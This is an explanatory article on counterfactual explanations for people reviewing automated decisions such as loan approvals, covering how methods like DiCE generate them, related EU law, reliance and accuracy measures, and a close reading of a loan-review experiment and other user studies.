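# Counterfactual explanations for people reviewing automated decisions: how understandable they seem and how much they help

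## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what does a reviewer need from it?

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in a case for an automated system to give a different output. Lenders, employers and public offices use such systems to score people, and often a human reviewer sees each output and makes or confirms the final decision. Researchers have begun to test whether counterfactual explanations help reviewers do this well. In a loan-approval experiment in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), participants rated counterfactual explanations harder to understand than explanations that show how much each attribute counted, but there were signs that they decided more accurately with the counterfactual ones.

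### One rejected loan, four explanations

In an invented example, an applicant earns £28,000 a year, wants to borrow £18,000 and missed one payment in the past year. A bank's system gives him a score of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is below the bank's threshold of 0.50, so the output is "reject". The table has four explanations of that output.

| Style | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Feature-based | Missed payment: −0.31. Loan amount: −0.14. Income: +0.06. |
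| Rule-based | If an applicant missed a payment in the past year and wants more than £15,000: reject. Precision 96%, coverage 12%. |
| Example-based | Three similar past applicants. Income £27,500, loan £17,000, one missed payment: reject. Income £29,000, loan £19,000, one missed payment: reject. Income £28,500, loan £16,500, no missed payment: approve. |
| Counterfactual | The output would have been "approve" with no missed payment; or with a loan of £12,000; or with an income of £33,000 and a loan of £14,500. |

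The feature-based numbers are contributions to the score. If the average applicant at this bank scores 0.69, the three contributions add up to the gap between 0.69 and 0.30. Cau and Spano computed theirs with a method called SHAP, which adds the attributes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in score when each one is added. The reviewer can see at a glance that the missed payment contributed most, but not how much smaller the loan would have to be for the output to flip, because −0.14 is the effect of the whole £18,000 rather than a rate per thousand pounds.

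The rule's precision is the share of applicants meeting its conditions who get this output, and its coverage is the share of all applicants who meet them. The Anchors method, which Cau and Spano used, looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those above a set precision (95% in their case). The reviewer learns that income hardly matters once both conditions hold. But the rule doesn't show what happens to the 88% of applicants outside it, so someone who applies for £14,900 to fall outside it may still be refused.

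Examples are concrete, and a loan officer may find it natural to compare one applicant with another, but she has to work out for herself which difference mattered. Cau and Spano labelled each of the three nearest past cases with the system's own prediction, not what happened to the loan, so two similar rejections may both be mistakes.

The counterfactuals in that experiment looked much like the examples, with three rows and the differing values highlighted, but they need not be real cases. An algorithm searches for a case, such as an application for £12,000 with this income and this missed payment, where the system's output changes. This shows the reviewer where the system's decision boundary lies near this applicant. It doesn't show her how much weight the system gives each factor overall, and the screen may leave out many other changes that would also alter the output.

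All four leave out the thing she most wants to know, which is whether this applicant would repay.

### The applicant's question and the reviewer's

Counterfactual explanations became prominent as a proposal for the decision subject, the person about whom the system produces its output, rather than for the reviewer. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the example of a lender who refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 but would have offered it at £45,000. In general form, the explanation is that the system returned score *p* because the variables *V* had the values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on; if *V* had instead had the values *v*₁′, *v*₂′ and so on, with all other variables constant, it would have returned *p*′. Ideally the values change as little as possible. The paper calls this the "closest possible world",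 a phrase borrowed from philosophy, but adds that several different counterfactuals may often be more useful than the single closest one.

They thought an explanation should help the decision subject act. It had three aims: to help the person understand the decision, to give them grounds for contesting it, and to show them what to change to get a better result next time. None of these requires explaining the system's inner workings, which may involve millions of variables and which companies have reasons to keep secret.

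An applicant who wants to act can take the output as given. If a loan of £12,000 would have been approved, he can ask for £12,000. The reviewer has to judge whether the output is right, so for her the counterfactual is only evidence about the system, which she has to combine with her own knowledge. Suppose she knows that the missed payment was the bank's error. The first counterfactual then shows that the rejection depends on that one entry, which gives her good reason to overrule the decision. The feature-based display would have made her suspicious of the entry without showing whether removing it was enough to change the outcome. If she knows nothing beyond what is on the form, she can only ask whether it seems sensible for £6,000 to change the decision, and the quality of her answer will depend on how well she understands lending.

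A counterfactual can accurately describe how a system reached its decision even when the decision is wrong, and the reviewer will receive it in the same format either way. Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017, though for another purpose, that a counterfactual of this kind describes what the system "believes", which need not reflect reality. Their example is someone who trusts a person more because that person is a Capricorn. "If she were not a Capricorn, I would trust her less" accurately explains that trust, even though being a Capricorn is a terrible reason for it.

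Applicants and reviewers may also want different counterfactuals. An applicant can't act on being told that he would have got the loan if he were ten years younger, but a reviewer might learn more from that than from anything else on the screen, because it shows that age affected the decision.

### Legal background

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act (European Commission consolidated text) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it (automation bias), and disregard or reverse it. Credit assessment is among the high-risk uses, according to the National Law Review. These duties do not apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit,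 and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

*Article 86* of the same Act, in the European Commission's version, entitles a decision subject whom the decision seriously affects to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This article was not postponed, and the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. However, the right covers only decisions that rest on certain high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk start in December 2027, so it is unclear how a rejected applicant could use the right before then. The right also does not apply where other EU law already provides it.

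The main candidate for such other law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that it contained no binding right to an explanation. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a woman whom a mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22). The court found that the GDPR does give people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation", mainly so that they can express their view and contest the decision. A complex formula would not satisfy that right, nor would a detailed description of every step.

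Paragraph 62 of the judgment comes close to the 2017 proposal. Under it, the Austrian court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the woman how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result. The paragraph concerns profiling of the kind in this case and leaves the finding to the national court. The formal ruling requires an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" and does not mention varied data. So a lender that offers a counterfactual has some support from the Court, but an applicant cannot rely on this judgment to demand one.

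The passage is also about what the decision subject should receive. The GDPR covers human review in a different provision, Article 22(3), which guarantees the right to obtain human intervention for many fully automated decisions. Neither that provision nor Article 14 prescribes a style of explanation for the person who intervenes. Experiments are needed to determine whether a counterfactual helps that person.

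### How experiments measure help

Decision accuracy is the share of a reviewer's final decisions that match the true outcome. Reliance is the reviewer's agreement with the system's output. Overreliance means following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting its output when it is right.

Reliance alone is weak evidence of quality. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will perform well while merely complying. The first two rows below use nine loan applications to reproduce a numerical example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022). The system is right on six applications and wrong on three. Because the decision is yes or no, a reviewer who rejects a wrong output is left with the right answer.

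| Reviewer | Right outputs followed (of 6) | Wrong outputs followed (of 3) | Reliance | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 67% | 100% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 67% | 33% |
| C | 6 | 3 | 100% | 67% |
| D | 4 | 1 | 56% | 67% |

A and B agree with the system equally often, but A is three times as accurate. C and D are equally accurate, although C never overrules the system and D overrules it four times, correcting two of its three errors and rejecting two correct decisions.

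A little algebra makes the link general. Let *a* be the share of cases on which the system is right, *p* the share of right outputs that the reviewer follows, and *q* the share of wrong outputs that she follows. Then:

- reliance = *ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*
- decision accuracy = *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

Overreliance is *q* and underreliance is 1 − *p*. If an explanation only makes reviewers more likely to agree with the system, so that *p* and *q* both rise by *d*, accuracy changes by (2*a* − 1)*d*. This is a gain whenever the system is right more than half the time. With the nine applications above, a rise of 15 percentage points in both would add 5 points of accuracy, even though reviewers would be no better at telling good outputs from bad. An increase in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of better judgment without separate figures for *p* and *q*. The size of the increase also depends on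 the mix of cases, which researchers choose in an experiment.

Papers define appropriate reliance and overreliance differently. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) defines "appropriate reliance" as following correct predictions and departing from incorrect ones, which for a yes-or-no decision is the same as decision accuracy. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition, counting overreliance only when someone first gives a correct answer alone and then abandons it for the system's wrong one. This better isolates the system's influence because it excludes mistakes the person would have made unaided. But researchers can use the stricter measure only if they collect a first answer before showing the output, and in practice many reviewers see the recommendation straight away. Cau and Spano used the looser kind of measure, recording whether each decision agreed with the prediction.

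The remaining measures cover the reviewer's understanding and effort. Perceived understandability is how easy people say an explanation is to understand. Cau and Spano asked participants once, at the end of the experiment, how far they agreed on a five-point scale that the explanation "was easy to understand". Objective understanding is how well people answer test questions about the system, such as whether it would approve the applicant above for £11,000. Cognitive load is the mental effort a task takes, which Cau and Spano measured in the same experiment with a single seven-point rating of how difficult participants found the loan tasks. Someone could consistently rate the explanation as hard to understand and the loan decisions as easy, because the two ratings are about different things.

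Ratings are much cheaper to collect than measures of performance, but evidence from *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) suggests they are a poor substitute. Among participants who had AI support, ratings of mental demand showed no correlation with how much they learned. People who felt more connected to the AI, on a scale that included questions about trust, tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.26, where 1 would be perfect), but they also tended to overrely on it more (0.22).

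## How are counterfactuals generated, and do the usual quality criteria match what people find clear?

An algorithm that generates counterfactuals searches for a version of the case that gets the other output but stays close to the original. Closeness matters because almost any rejected application would be approved if enough of it changed, and a case that has nothing in common with the applicant explains nothing about him. Most methods combine the two requirements into one number, the loss, and search for the case that minimizes it. Researchers chose the components of the loss mostly by reasoning about what people would want, and tests with people are still uncommon. *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI* (Domnich, 2025) cites a 2021 survey in which only 21 of 100 studies of counterfactual methods had tested their method on users.

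### The 2017 loss function

When engineers train a model, they adjust its internal weights until its outputs fit the data. Wachter and colleagues turned this procedure around, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the case. For an original case *x*, they look for the changed case *x*′ that minimises

*λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *f*(*x*′) is the system's score for the changed case and *y*′ is the score it should reach. The first term is proportional to the square of the gap between these two scores. The second term, *d*, is the distance between the changed case and the original. *λ* sets how much weight the gap gets relative to the distance. The algorithm solves the problem for one value of *λ*, then raises *λ* and solves again until the score is close enough to the target.

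Take the rejected applicant again. He earns £28,000, wants £18,000 and missed one payment, and he scored 0.30 when he needed 0.50. Suppose the bank computes the score as follows, with money in thousands of pounds and the missed payment as 1 or 0:

score = 0.72 + 0.02 × income − 0.035 × loan − 0.35 × missed payment

For now, the missed payment is held fixed, so only income and loan may change. To measure distance in a common unit, Wachter and colleagues divide the size of each change by the attribute's median absolute deviation, which is the median gap between people's values and the middle value, and then add up the results. If this deviation is £5,000 for income and £4,000 for loans, a £5,000 rise in income is one unit of distance and adds 0.10 to the score. A £4,000 cut in the loan is also one unit but adds 0.14. Because cutting the loan raises the score more per unit of distance, the closest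 counterfactual changes only the loan.

How far the loan falls depends on *λ*. At *λ* = 10, the lowest loss comes from changing nothing, because *λ* puts too little weight on missing the target score. At *λ* = 100, the lowest loss comes from a loan of £13,306, which scores 0.464 and is still rejected. At *λ* = 1,000, the loan is £12,388 and scores 0.496. As *λ* grows, the loan approaches the true boundary, just under £12,286.

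If the algorithm instead squares each change before adding, it penalises one large change more than two moderate ones, so the closest counterfactual becomes an income of £31,380 and a loan of £14,215. Each counterfactual is the closest under its own distance measure, and both are true of the system. But the first gives the reviewer a specific question to consider, whether a loan about £5,700 smaller should turn a bad risk into a good one. The second combines two changes and doesn't show her what either would have achieved alone.

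Wachter and colleagues found the same thing with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance-exam score and race. Before they corrected for the attributes' different ranges, one counterfactual required a grade average of −1.6. After the correction, counterfactuals based on squared distance still slightly changed the earlier grades along with the exam score, while those based on summed distance left the grades unchanged. The search also produced fractional values for race, so they ran it once with each permitted value and kept the closer result. The counterfactuals for the Black students in the sample then included being white, which exposed a bias in the model.

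They preferred the summed distance partly because it tends to change few attributes, which they thought made counterfactuals "much easier to communicate and comprehend", but they did not test this on anyone. *RecourseBench* (2026), a software framework for comparing methods, still prefers changes to fewer attributes as "cognitively and operationally simpler".

### How DiCE generates several counterfactuals at once

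Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, the method behind the three counterfactuals per application in Cau and Spano's experiment. It searches for *k* counterfactuals *c*₁ to *c*ₖ together, by minimising

(1/*k*) Σ yloss(*f*(*c*ᵢ), *y*) + (*λ*₁/*k*) Σ dist(*c*ᵢ, *x*) − *λ*₂ det(*K*)

The first term is the average miss and the second is the average distance from the original. The third measures how varied the set is and is subtracted, so more variety lowers the loss.

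The 2017 version squares the miss, which is the gap between the model's score and the target. This penalises scores above the target as well as below it, and a target of 1 pushes the case much further than is needed to change the decision. DiCE uses a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the model is confident enough in the new output and stays there. By the formula in the paper, this happens at a probability of about 0.73. The hinge loss therefore still favours scores above the 0.50 needed for approval, while the distance term favours staying close to the original case. A counterfactual may land some way past the approval threshold, so a reviewer who reads "a loan of £12,000" as the most this applicant could have borrowed may be wrong.

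To measure variety, DiCE computes 1/(1 + the distance between them) for each pair of counterfactuals. This value is 1 when the two are identical and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart. DiCE arranges the values in a square grid, *K*, and takes its determinant, a single number that is zero when two rows are identical. For two counterfactuals at distance *D*, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + *D*)².

In the loan example, suppose one counterfactual is the loan of £12,285 and the algorithm must choose a second. The table uses summed distances and the paper's *λ*₁ of 0.5. It omits the first term because all the cases are on the approval line.

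| Second counterfactual | Average distance from the original | Diversity | Loss if *λ*₂ = 0 | Loss if *λ*₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan of £12,285 again | 1.43 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Income of £29,000 and loan of £12,857 | 1.46 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Income of £38,000 | 1.71 | 0.95 | 0.86 | −0.09 |

The diversity term gives the reviewer two separate routes to approval, though the second is further away. Without it, the best choice would be to show the same counterfactual twice. She can learn more from this pair than from two near-copies. An extra £10,000 of income has the same effect on the score as borrowing about £5,700 less, so £1 of loan counts as much as £1.75 of income. Because this score is linear, the two points determine the entire boundary for people with one missed payment. A real model's boundary usually bends, so she would learn less about it from two points.

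Mothilal and colleagues tried a range of weights for proximity (*λ*₁) and diversity (*λ*₂), then chose 0.5 and 1 based on how close and diverse the resulting counterfactuals were. They did not ask people which balance they found helpful.

The search starts from random cases and moves each one step by step in the direction that lowers the loss, for up to 5,000 steps. The original method therefore needs a model whose score changes smoothly with its inputs. The number of changed attributes doesn't change smoothly, so it can't go into the loss. Instead, a clean-up after the search makes the result sparser by restoring small changes to their original values, one at a time, for as long as the output stays flipped. If the search returned an income of £28,600 and a loan of £12,000, restoring the income would leave a score of 0.51, which is still an approval, so the clean-up would drop the income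 change. If it returned an income of £33,000 and a loan of £14,500, restoring either one would bring back the rejection, so both changes would stay.

This step only affects small changes to numerical attributes, so larger unnecessary changes can remain. In one example from the paper, a model predicted that a borrower with an income of $69,996 would default. One of the four counterfactuals that changed the prediction to repayment had a lower income, $61,477, along with a better loan grade and a different loan purpose. The better grade probably changed the prediction, but a reviewer could easily conclude that the lower income helped.

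### Who decides what may change

DiCE lets users weight attributes by how hard they are to change, limit their ranges, or forbid changes to some of them. Mothilal and colleagues designed these controls with the decision subject in mind, but they can remove the counterfactual that is most useful to a reviewer. In their example from US bail data, the model predicted that a Black defendant would reoffend, and one counterfactual changed the prediction by changing only the defendant's race. Forbidding changes to race would have made the set of explanations more actionable, but it would also have hidden the reason to distrust the model.

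The missed payment raises a milder version of the problem. It is in the past, so a tool built for applicants would probably lock it. If the designer unlocks it, whether it appears first depends on how the tool calculates distance, even when the applicant and the bank's model stay the same. If a change of category counts as one unit and all the changes are added up, the missed payment is closest, at 1 against 1.43 for the loan. DiCE's formula averages the numerical and categorical attributes separately, which gives 1 for the missed payment and 0.71 for the loan, so the loan comes first.

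### The criteria that researchers compute

Four properties recur in this literature, besides the basic requirement that the output really does flip:

- Proximity is closeness to the original case.
- Sparsity is fewness of changed attributes.
- Diversity is the difference among the counterfactuals shown.
- Plausibility is the realism of the changed case.

*CEL* (2026), a recent library and benchmark, scores methods on all of these except diversity. Plausibility is the hardest to define. Some researchers measure it by the distance from the changed case to the nearest real case, and others by the probability of the changed case under a statistical model of the data. Domnich finds no standard approach.

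DiCE has no plausibility term in its loss and changes attributes independently. On US census data, over a third of the counterfactuals that changed a person's education were impossible, mostly because the person gained a degree without getting older. Mothilal and colleagues filter out these counterfactuals afterwards if the user supplies the rule that education takes time.

The criteria also conflict. DiCE produced valid counterfactuals nearly every time on four datasets, and on loan data their diversity reached eleven times that of the simpler methods. However, they were further from the original cases.

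Mothilal and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals would help someone understand the model, using an algorithm in place of a person. The algorithm was given only the original case and its counterfactuals, and predicted the model's output on new cases by copying the nearest example. With four counterfactuals on the census data, it scored 0.44 on a measure that combines false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.19 for LIME, a feature-based method. This shows that the counterfactuals contain usable information about the model's decision boundary, but not that a person would extract it, since a person can tire or misread a table. Mothilal and colleagues left the behavioural study to others.

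### Computed scores against people's ratings

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, directly compared computed criteria with human ratings. They computed seven criteria for each of 85 counterfactuals from three datasets on poisonous mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. They then recruited 167 people online to rate the counterfactuals. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings on five questions: whether the predicted class was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

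Across all 85, six of the seven criteria, including sparsity and proximity, had almost no correlation with the average rating (less than 0.1 in either direction). The seventh, the "trust score", had a correlation of 0.31, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The score measures how much closer the changed case is to real cases of its new class than to those of any other class, and doesn't involve human trust.

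Results differed between the datasets. For mushrooms, several criteria, including the number and size of the changes, correlated with some of the ratings at −0.38 to −0.64, which Liedeker and colleagues read as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, people seemed to prefer explanations that covered more of what influenced the model's prediction, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.52. For heart disease there was no clear pattern. The direction of these preferences is less certain than the differences between datasets, because 1 on the rating scale meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing the scale before calculating the correlations. If it wasn't reversed, the preferences run the other way.

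Combinations of the criteria did not predict ratings well either. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of statistical model, and every kind they could fit reliably did worse, on average, than guessing the mean rating.

These results don't show that the criteria are worthless. With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. Individual raters agreed little with each other, and noisy ratings weaken any correlation. All the counterfactuals came from one method, which already looks for close and realistic cases, so few of them may have been really bad. "Diversity" here meant how unrelated the changed attributes within a single counterfactual were, so the study didn't test showing people several different counterfactuals, as DiCE does. But at least for these datasets, the study does rule out a computed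 score good enough to replace asking people.

The five ratings were also so strongly correlated that one underlying factor explained 74% of their variation. People who found an explanation satisfying tended to rate it as understandable and plausible too. A rating of understandability may therefore partly reflect a general impression of the explanation.

### Preferences of people who would have to act

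Much of the other evidence concerns recourse, the steps a decision subject could take to get a different output. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, report that people preferred the counterfactual favoured by proximity in only 63.81% of cases, where chance would give 50%. The figure comes from a pilot in which 20 crowd workers each saw 20 pairs of counterfactuals for invented loan rejections. The pairs were chosen so that one option was closer by plain distance and the other was closer after weighting each attribute by how hard the researchers thought it was to change. The result therefore compares plain distance with one alternative on cases where they disagree, and can't be read as a general rate of agreement between proximity and people's preferences.

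The workers disagreed with the researchers' weights and with each other. One would rather move from a private to a government job than borrow less. For the main study, Choudhury and colleagues therefore interviewed 41 people twice. They used 25 choices from the first interview to estimate each person's weights, meaning how hard that person found each change. In the second interview, people chose the option that was closer by their own weights 80.2% of the time. People also had limits on what they would consider. One rejected any plan that needed a credit score above 780, because getting there would take years of on-time payments. Rounding the numbers did not change people's choices.

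The researchers used this to build a two-stage model of preference. A person first discards any option with a change beyond their limit, then picks the one with the smallest personally weighted distance. The model predicted 27 of 32 choices (84.37%), but with so few choices the 95% interval runs from roughly 68% to 93%. In all 32, both options had already passed the first stage, so the figure tests only the second. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that they built and tested the model on the same interviews, which may overstate its accuracy. The rise from 63.81% to 84.37% does not measure an improvement, because the two figures come from different people and different pairs.

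Other studies of recourse disagree about whether plain distance predicts which plans people will accept. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested the assumption that people accept the plans that require the least change. According to Choudhury and colleagues, they found that willingness to accept a plan did not follow its proximity or sparsity. But *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a human study in which distance correlated moderately with willingness to act. In *GAM Coach* (2023), the 41 participants who used an interactive loan tool chose plans that changed an average of only 2.11 of 20 attributes. They liked small changes, and they often saved more than one plan, which suggests that they valued having alternatives.

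Most likely, people who must act on a counterfactual prefer few and small changes, other things being equal, but by "small" they mean changes that take them little effort, which standard distance measures capture poorly. Effort is irrelevant to a reviewer, who won't have to make the change.

In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) also found that feasibility was one of the two strongest predictors of satisfaction with a counterfactual. They recruited 206 people to rate 30 scenarios for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities, and analysed the answers of 196. Together the seven qualities accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in satisfaction. When the other ratings stayed the same, a one-point rise in feasibility went with a 0.36-point rise in satisfaction. The figure was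 the same for trust, meaning the belief that the change would bring about the result. Completeness came third, at 0.17.

Understandability had a slightly negative coefficient (−0.07) as a predictor of satisfaction, but this doesn't show that clarity makes people less satisfied. People were asked whether they had understood the phrasing, mainly to catch poor English, and most gave high marks. The ratings also overlap heavily, which makes small coefficients hard to interpret. The result does suggest that once people can follow the wording, their satisfaction depends on other things. It doesn't show which computed criteria designers should favour, because the predictors were human ratings, given by the same people who rated their satisfaction.

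None of these participants had to judge whether an output was correct, so a criterion that does not predict their ratings or preferences might still help a reviewer catch an error.

### Does plausibility help people learn?

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, measured participants' performance as well as their opinions. Participants played zookeepers who fed a pack of aliens by choosing amounts of five plants. The pack grew or shrank depending on how good the mixture was. After every two of the 12 feeding rounds, players saw which choices would have given a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, and the other saw plausible ones, which had to be real examples from the model's training data and so were often further from the player's choices.

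Players who saw the closest counterfactuals did better than those who saw plausible ones. Kuhl and colleagues had expected the opposite, since plausible counterfactuals show players realistic examples. The difference was clear only in the last two rounds and was not statistically significant when averaged over the whole game. Only 74 of the 100 players remained after careless participants were excluded, so the result needs repeating. The players' ratings did not reflect the difference in performance. Both groups said that they understood the feedback (an average of 4.12 out of 5 in the plausible group and 3.98 in the closest group) and found it about equally helpful. The more successful group was also no better at naming which plants mattered.

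The game differs from a reviewer's work in two ways. The model's output determined what happened to the pack, so it was never wrong and players had nothing to overrule. Players also knew nothing about alien diets, and Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a realistic example doesn't help someone who has no idea what is realistic. A small change from the player's own last choice was easier to use. A loan officer knows what ordinary applications look like and may notice when a counterfactual describes an applicant who could not exist. The alien game did not test whether that makes her decisions better.

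## What did the loan-approval experiment find?

Cau and Spano had participants review loan applications and decide on each one, using a system that was sometimes wrong. The journal *User Modeling and User-Adapted Interaction* published the experiment online in December 2025, after a preprint in May. There is fairly good evidence that participants found counterfactual explanations harder to understand, but much weaker evidence that they decided more accurately with them. The evidence for better accuracy may depend on three loan applications.

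### The set-up

The researchers recruited 288 adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Most had little experience with loan approval, averaging 1.83 on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (high). They were split into six groups of 48. One group saw only the loan application. Another also saw the system's output, its confidence in that output and its stated accuracy. Each of the other four groups saw all of this plus one type of explanation, which was feature-based, rule-based, example-based or counterfactual (three highlighted DiCE counterfactuals per application).

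The system was a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees (here, 100). Cau and Spano trained it on 80% of a public dataset of 614 loan requests, each with eleven attributes such as income and loan amount. It was right on 83% of the remaining requests, and participants saw this figure as its stated accuracy.

Each participant practised on eight applications, learning the right answer after each one, and then decided eight more without feedback. Everyone got the same applications in a shuffled order. Participants earned £2.70, plus a bonus of 12p for each correct decision in the second set. The bonus could not exceed 96p, though Cau and Spano call the task high-stakes because of it.

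An answer was correct if it matched the outcome in the dataset, accept or reject. That outcome appears to be whether the loan request was approved, not whether the borrower later repaid. If so, participants who scored well were matching an earlier lender's decisions, which is not quite the judgement a bank wants from a reviewer.

Participants saw the output and the explanation from the start, so they never recorded a decision of their own first. Cau and Spano list this as a limitation.

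### How participants did on the eight applications

Cau and Spano balanced the scored applications so that the system was right on five and wrong on three. Participants saw a stated accuracy of 83% and didn't know that it was 62.5% on these applications. The researchers wanted to see how far people would follow a system that was less accurate than stated. The table combines results from the 240 people who saw the system's output, whichever explanation they had.

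| System's output | Confidence | Right answer | Followed the output | Decided correctly | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | High | Accept | 90.4% | 90.4% | 3.1 |
| Reject | High | Reject | 85.4% | 85.4% | 3.3 |
| Accept | Low | Accept | 71.2% | 71.2% | 3.8 |
| Accept | Low | Accept | 56.2% | 56.2% | 3.7 |
| Reject | Low | Reject | 44.2% | 44.2% | 3.8 |
| Accept | Low | Reject | 72.1% | 27.9% | 3.5 |
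| Reject | High | Accept | 72.9% | 27.1% | 3.4 |
| Accept | High | Reject | 85.4% | 14.6% | 3.3 |

On average across the rows, participants decided correctly 69.5% of the time when the system was right, 23.2% of the time when it was wrong, and 52.1% of the time overall. Someone who always followed the system would have scored 62.5%, and someone who tossed a coin about 50%. Participants followed wrong outputs more often (76.8%) than right ones (69.5%).

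The confidence display probably explains much of this. People followed 83.5% of the high-confidence outputs and 60.9% of the low-confidence ones, one of the clearest effects in the study (log-odds 1.22, p < .01). But the display was a misleading guide for these eight applications, because two of the four high-confidence outputs were right, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones.

Participants could also easily have misread the scores as the system's chance of being right, when they were actually a rescaled measure of the model's uncertainty. The low scores ran from 9% to 43%. If a system had a 9% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, it would make sense to do the opposite of what it recommended. Cau and Spano acknowledge that the scores were uncalibrated, meaning that they had not been adjusted to match how often the system was right. The standard corrections they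 tried brought no real improvement.

All the groups that saw the system's output saw the same scores, so comparisons between explanation styles are still fair. However, people in these groups did little better than chance, and the mix of cases favored distrusting confident outputs.

### Which explanations seemed hard to understand

People generally found the explanations fairly easy to understand, giving them an average rating of 3.67 out of 5 across the four styles. The counterfactual group gave lower ratings than the feature-based group (p = .0152, adjusted for the six possible pairs of styles).

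The statistical test compares ranks, so its result gives a rough estimate of the difference in rank, but not directly the difference in points on the scale. If all 192 ratings were ordered from lowest to highest, the average counterfactual rating would be about 17 percentile points below the average feature-based one. The difference is noticeable, but many people in the counterfactual group will still have given higher ratings than many in the feature-based group.

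Participants rated counterfactuals as less understandable than feature-based explanations. Counterfactuals did not differ significantly from rule-based or example-based explanations. The three styles may still not be equally clear, because with 48 people per group the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. In the preprint's conclusion, Cau and Spano wrote more broadly that participants found counterfactuals less understandable than "other explanation types", but the journal version narrows this to "feature-based ones".

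Participants also rated how easy the "AI information" (the output, confidence and stated accuracy) was to understand. The counterfactual group gave lower ratings than the group with no explanation (adjusted p = .0389). Both groups saw the same kind of AI information, so the counterfactuals seem to have made that information feel harder to understand. This fits Liedeker and colleagues' finding that people's ratings of different qualities largely reflect one general impression. The groups did not differ in their ratings of the loan attributes.

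Each of these results comes from a single question, asked once, after people had worked through sixteen applications. People could give the same answer to the question about explanations because the table was hard to read or because it was easy to read but left the system's reasoning unclear.

The written comments don't single out counterfactuals as unclear:

| Style | Positive comments | Critical comments | What the critics said |
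|---|---|---|---|
| Example-based | 11 | 11 | Lacked detail, hard to trust fully |
| Feature-based | 8 | 10 | Didn't show why attributes had these weights |
| Rule-based | 12 | 12 | Hard to understand, no reasoning behind the rules |
| Counterfactual | 6 | 6 | Unclear or untrustworthy |

Counterfactuals drew the fewest criticisms and the fewest compliments. One participant valued "going through scenarios" to learn which attributes mattered most. Another found the explanation very helpful but had trouble trusting it without knowing how the system worked internally. The second comment is more about trust than clarity, and that participant could have given a low rating for either reason. Only twelve comments were about counterfactuals, too few to tell which concern was more common.

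### How strong is the accuracy result?

Cau and Spano predicted that feature-based explanations would lead to the most accurate decisions. This was one of five predictions they tested with regression models, so they divided the usual threshold of .05 by five and required a p-value below .01. The result for feature-based explanations did not meet this threshold (log-odds coefficient 0.34, p = .0349). The result for counterfactual explanations, which they report in a footnote, was closer but did not meet it either (coefficient 0.39, p = .0149).

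A log-odds coefficient of 0.39 corresponds to an odds ratio of *e*^0.39, or about 1.48. If people in the comparison group made half their decisions correctly, a group with this advantage would make 59.6% correctly, a gain of nearly 10 percentage points. The standard error of 0.16 gives a 95% interval for that gain from about 2 to 17 points. At the stricter level the researchers had set, the interval includes zero.

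The experiment was also too small to be conclusive. With that standard error and threshold, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 13 points and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones. An explanation style that raised accuracy by 5 points would be useful to a bank, but the experiment would usually have missed an effect that small.

Cau and Spano do not say which group the 0.39 is measured against. A regression of this kind compares each condition with one reference condition. Elsewhere they call the group without AI their baseline. If that group was also the reference here, 0.39 is the combined effect of seeing the output, the confidence, the stated accuracy and the counterfactuals. If the reference was the group that saw the output without an explanation, 0.39 estimates what the counterfactuals added.

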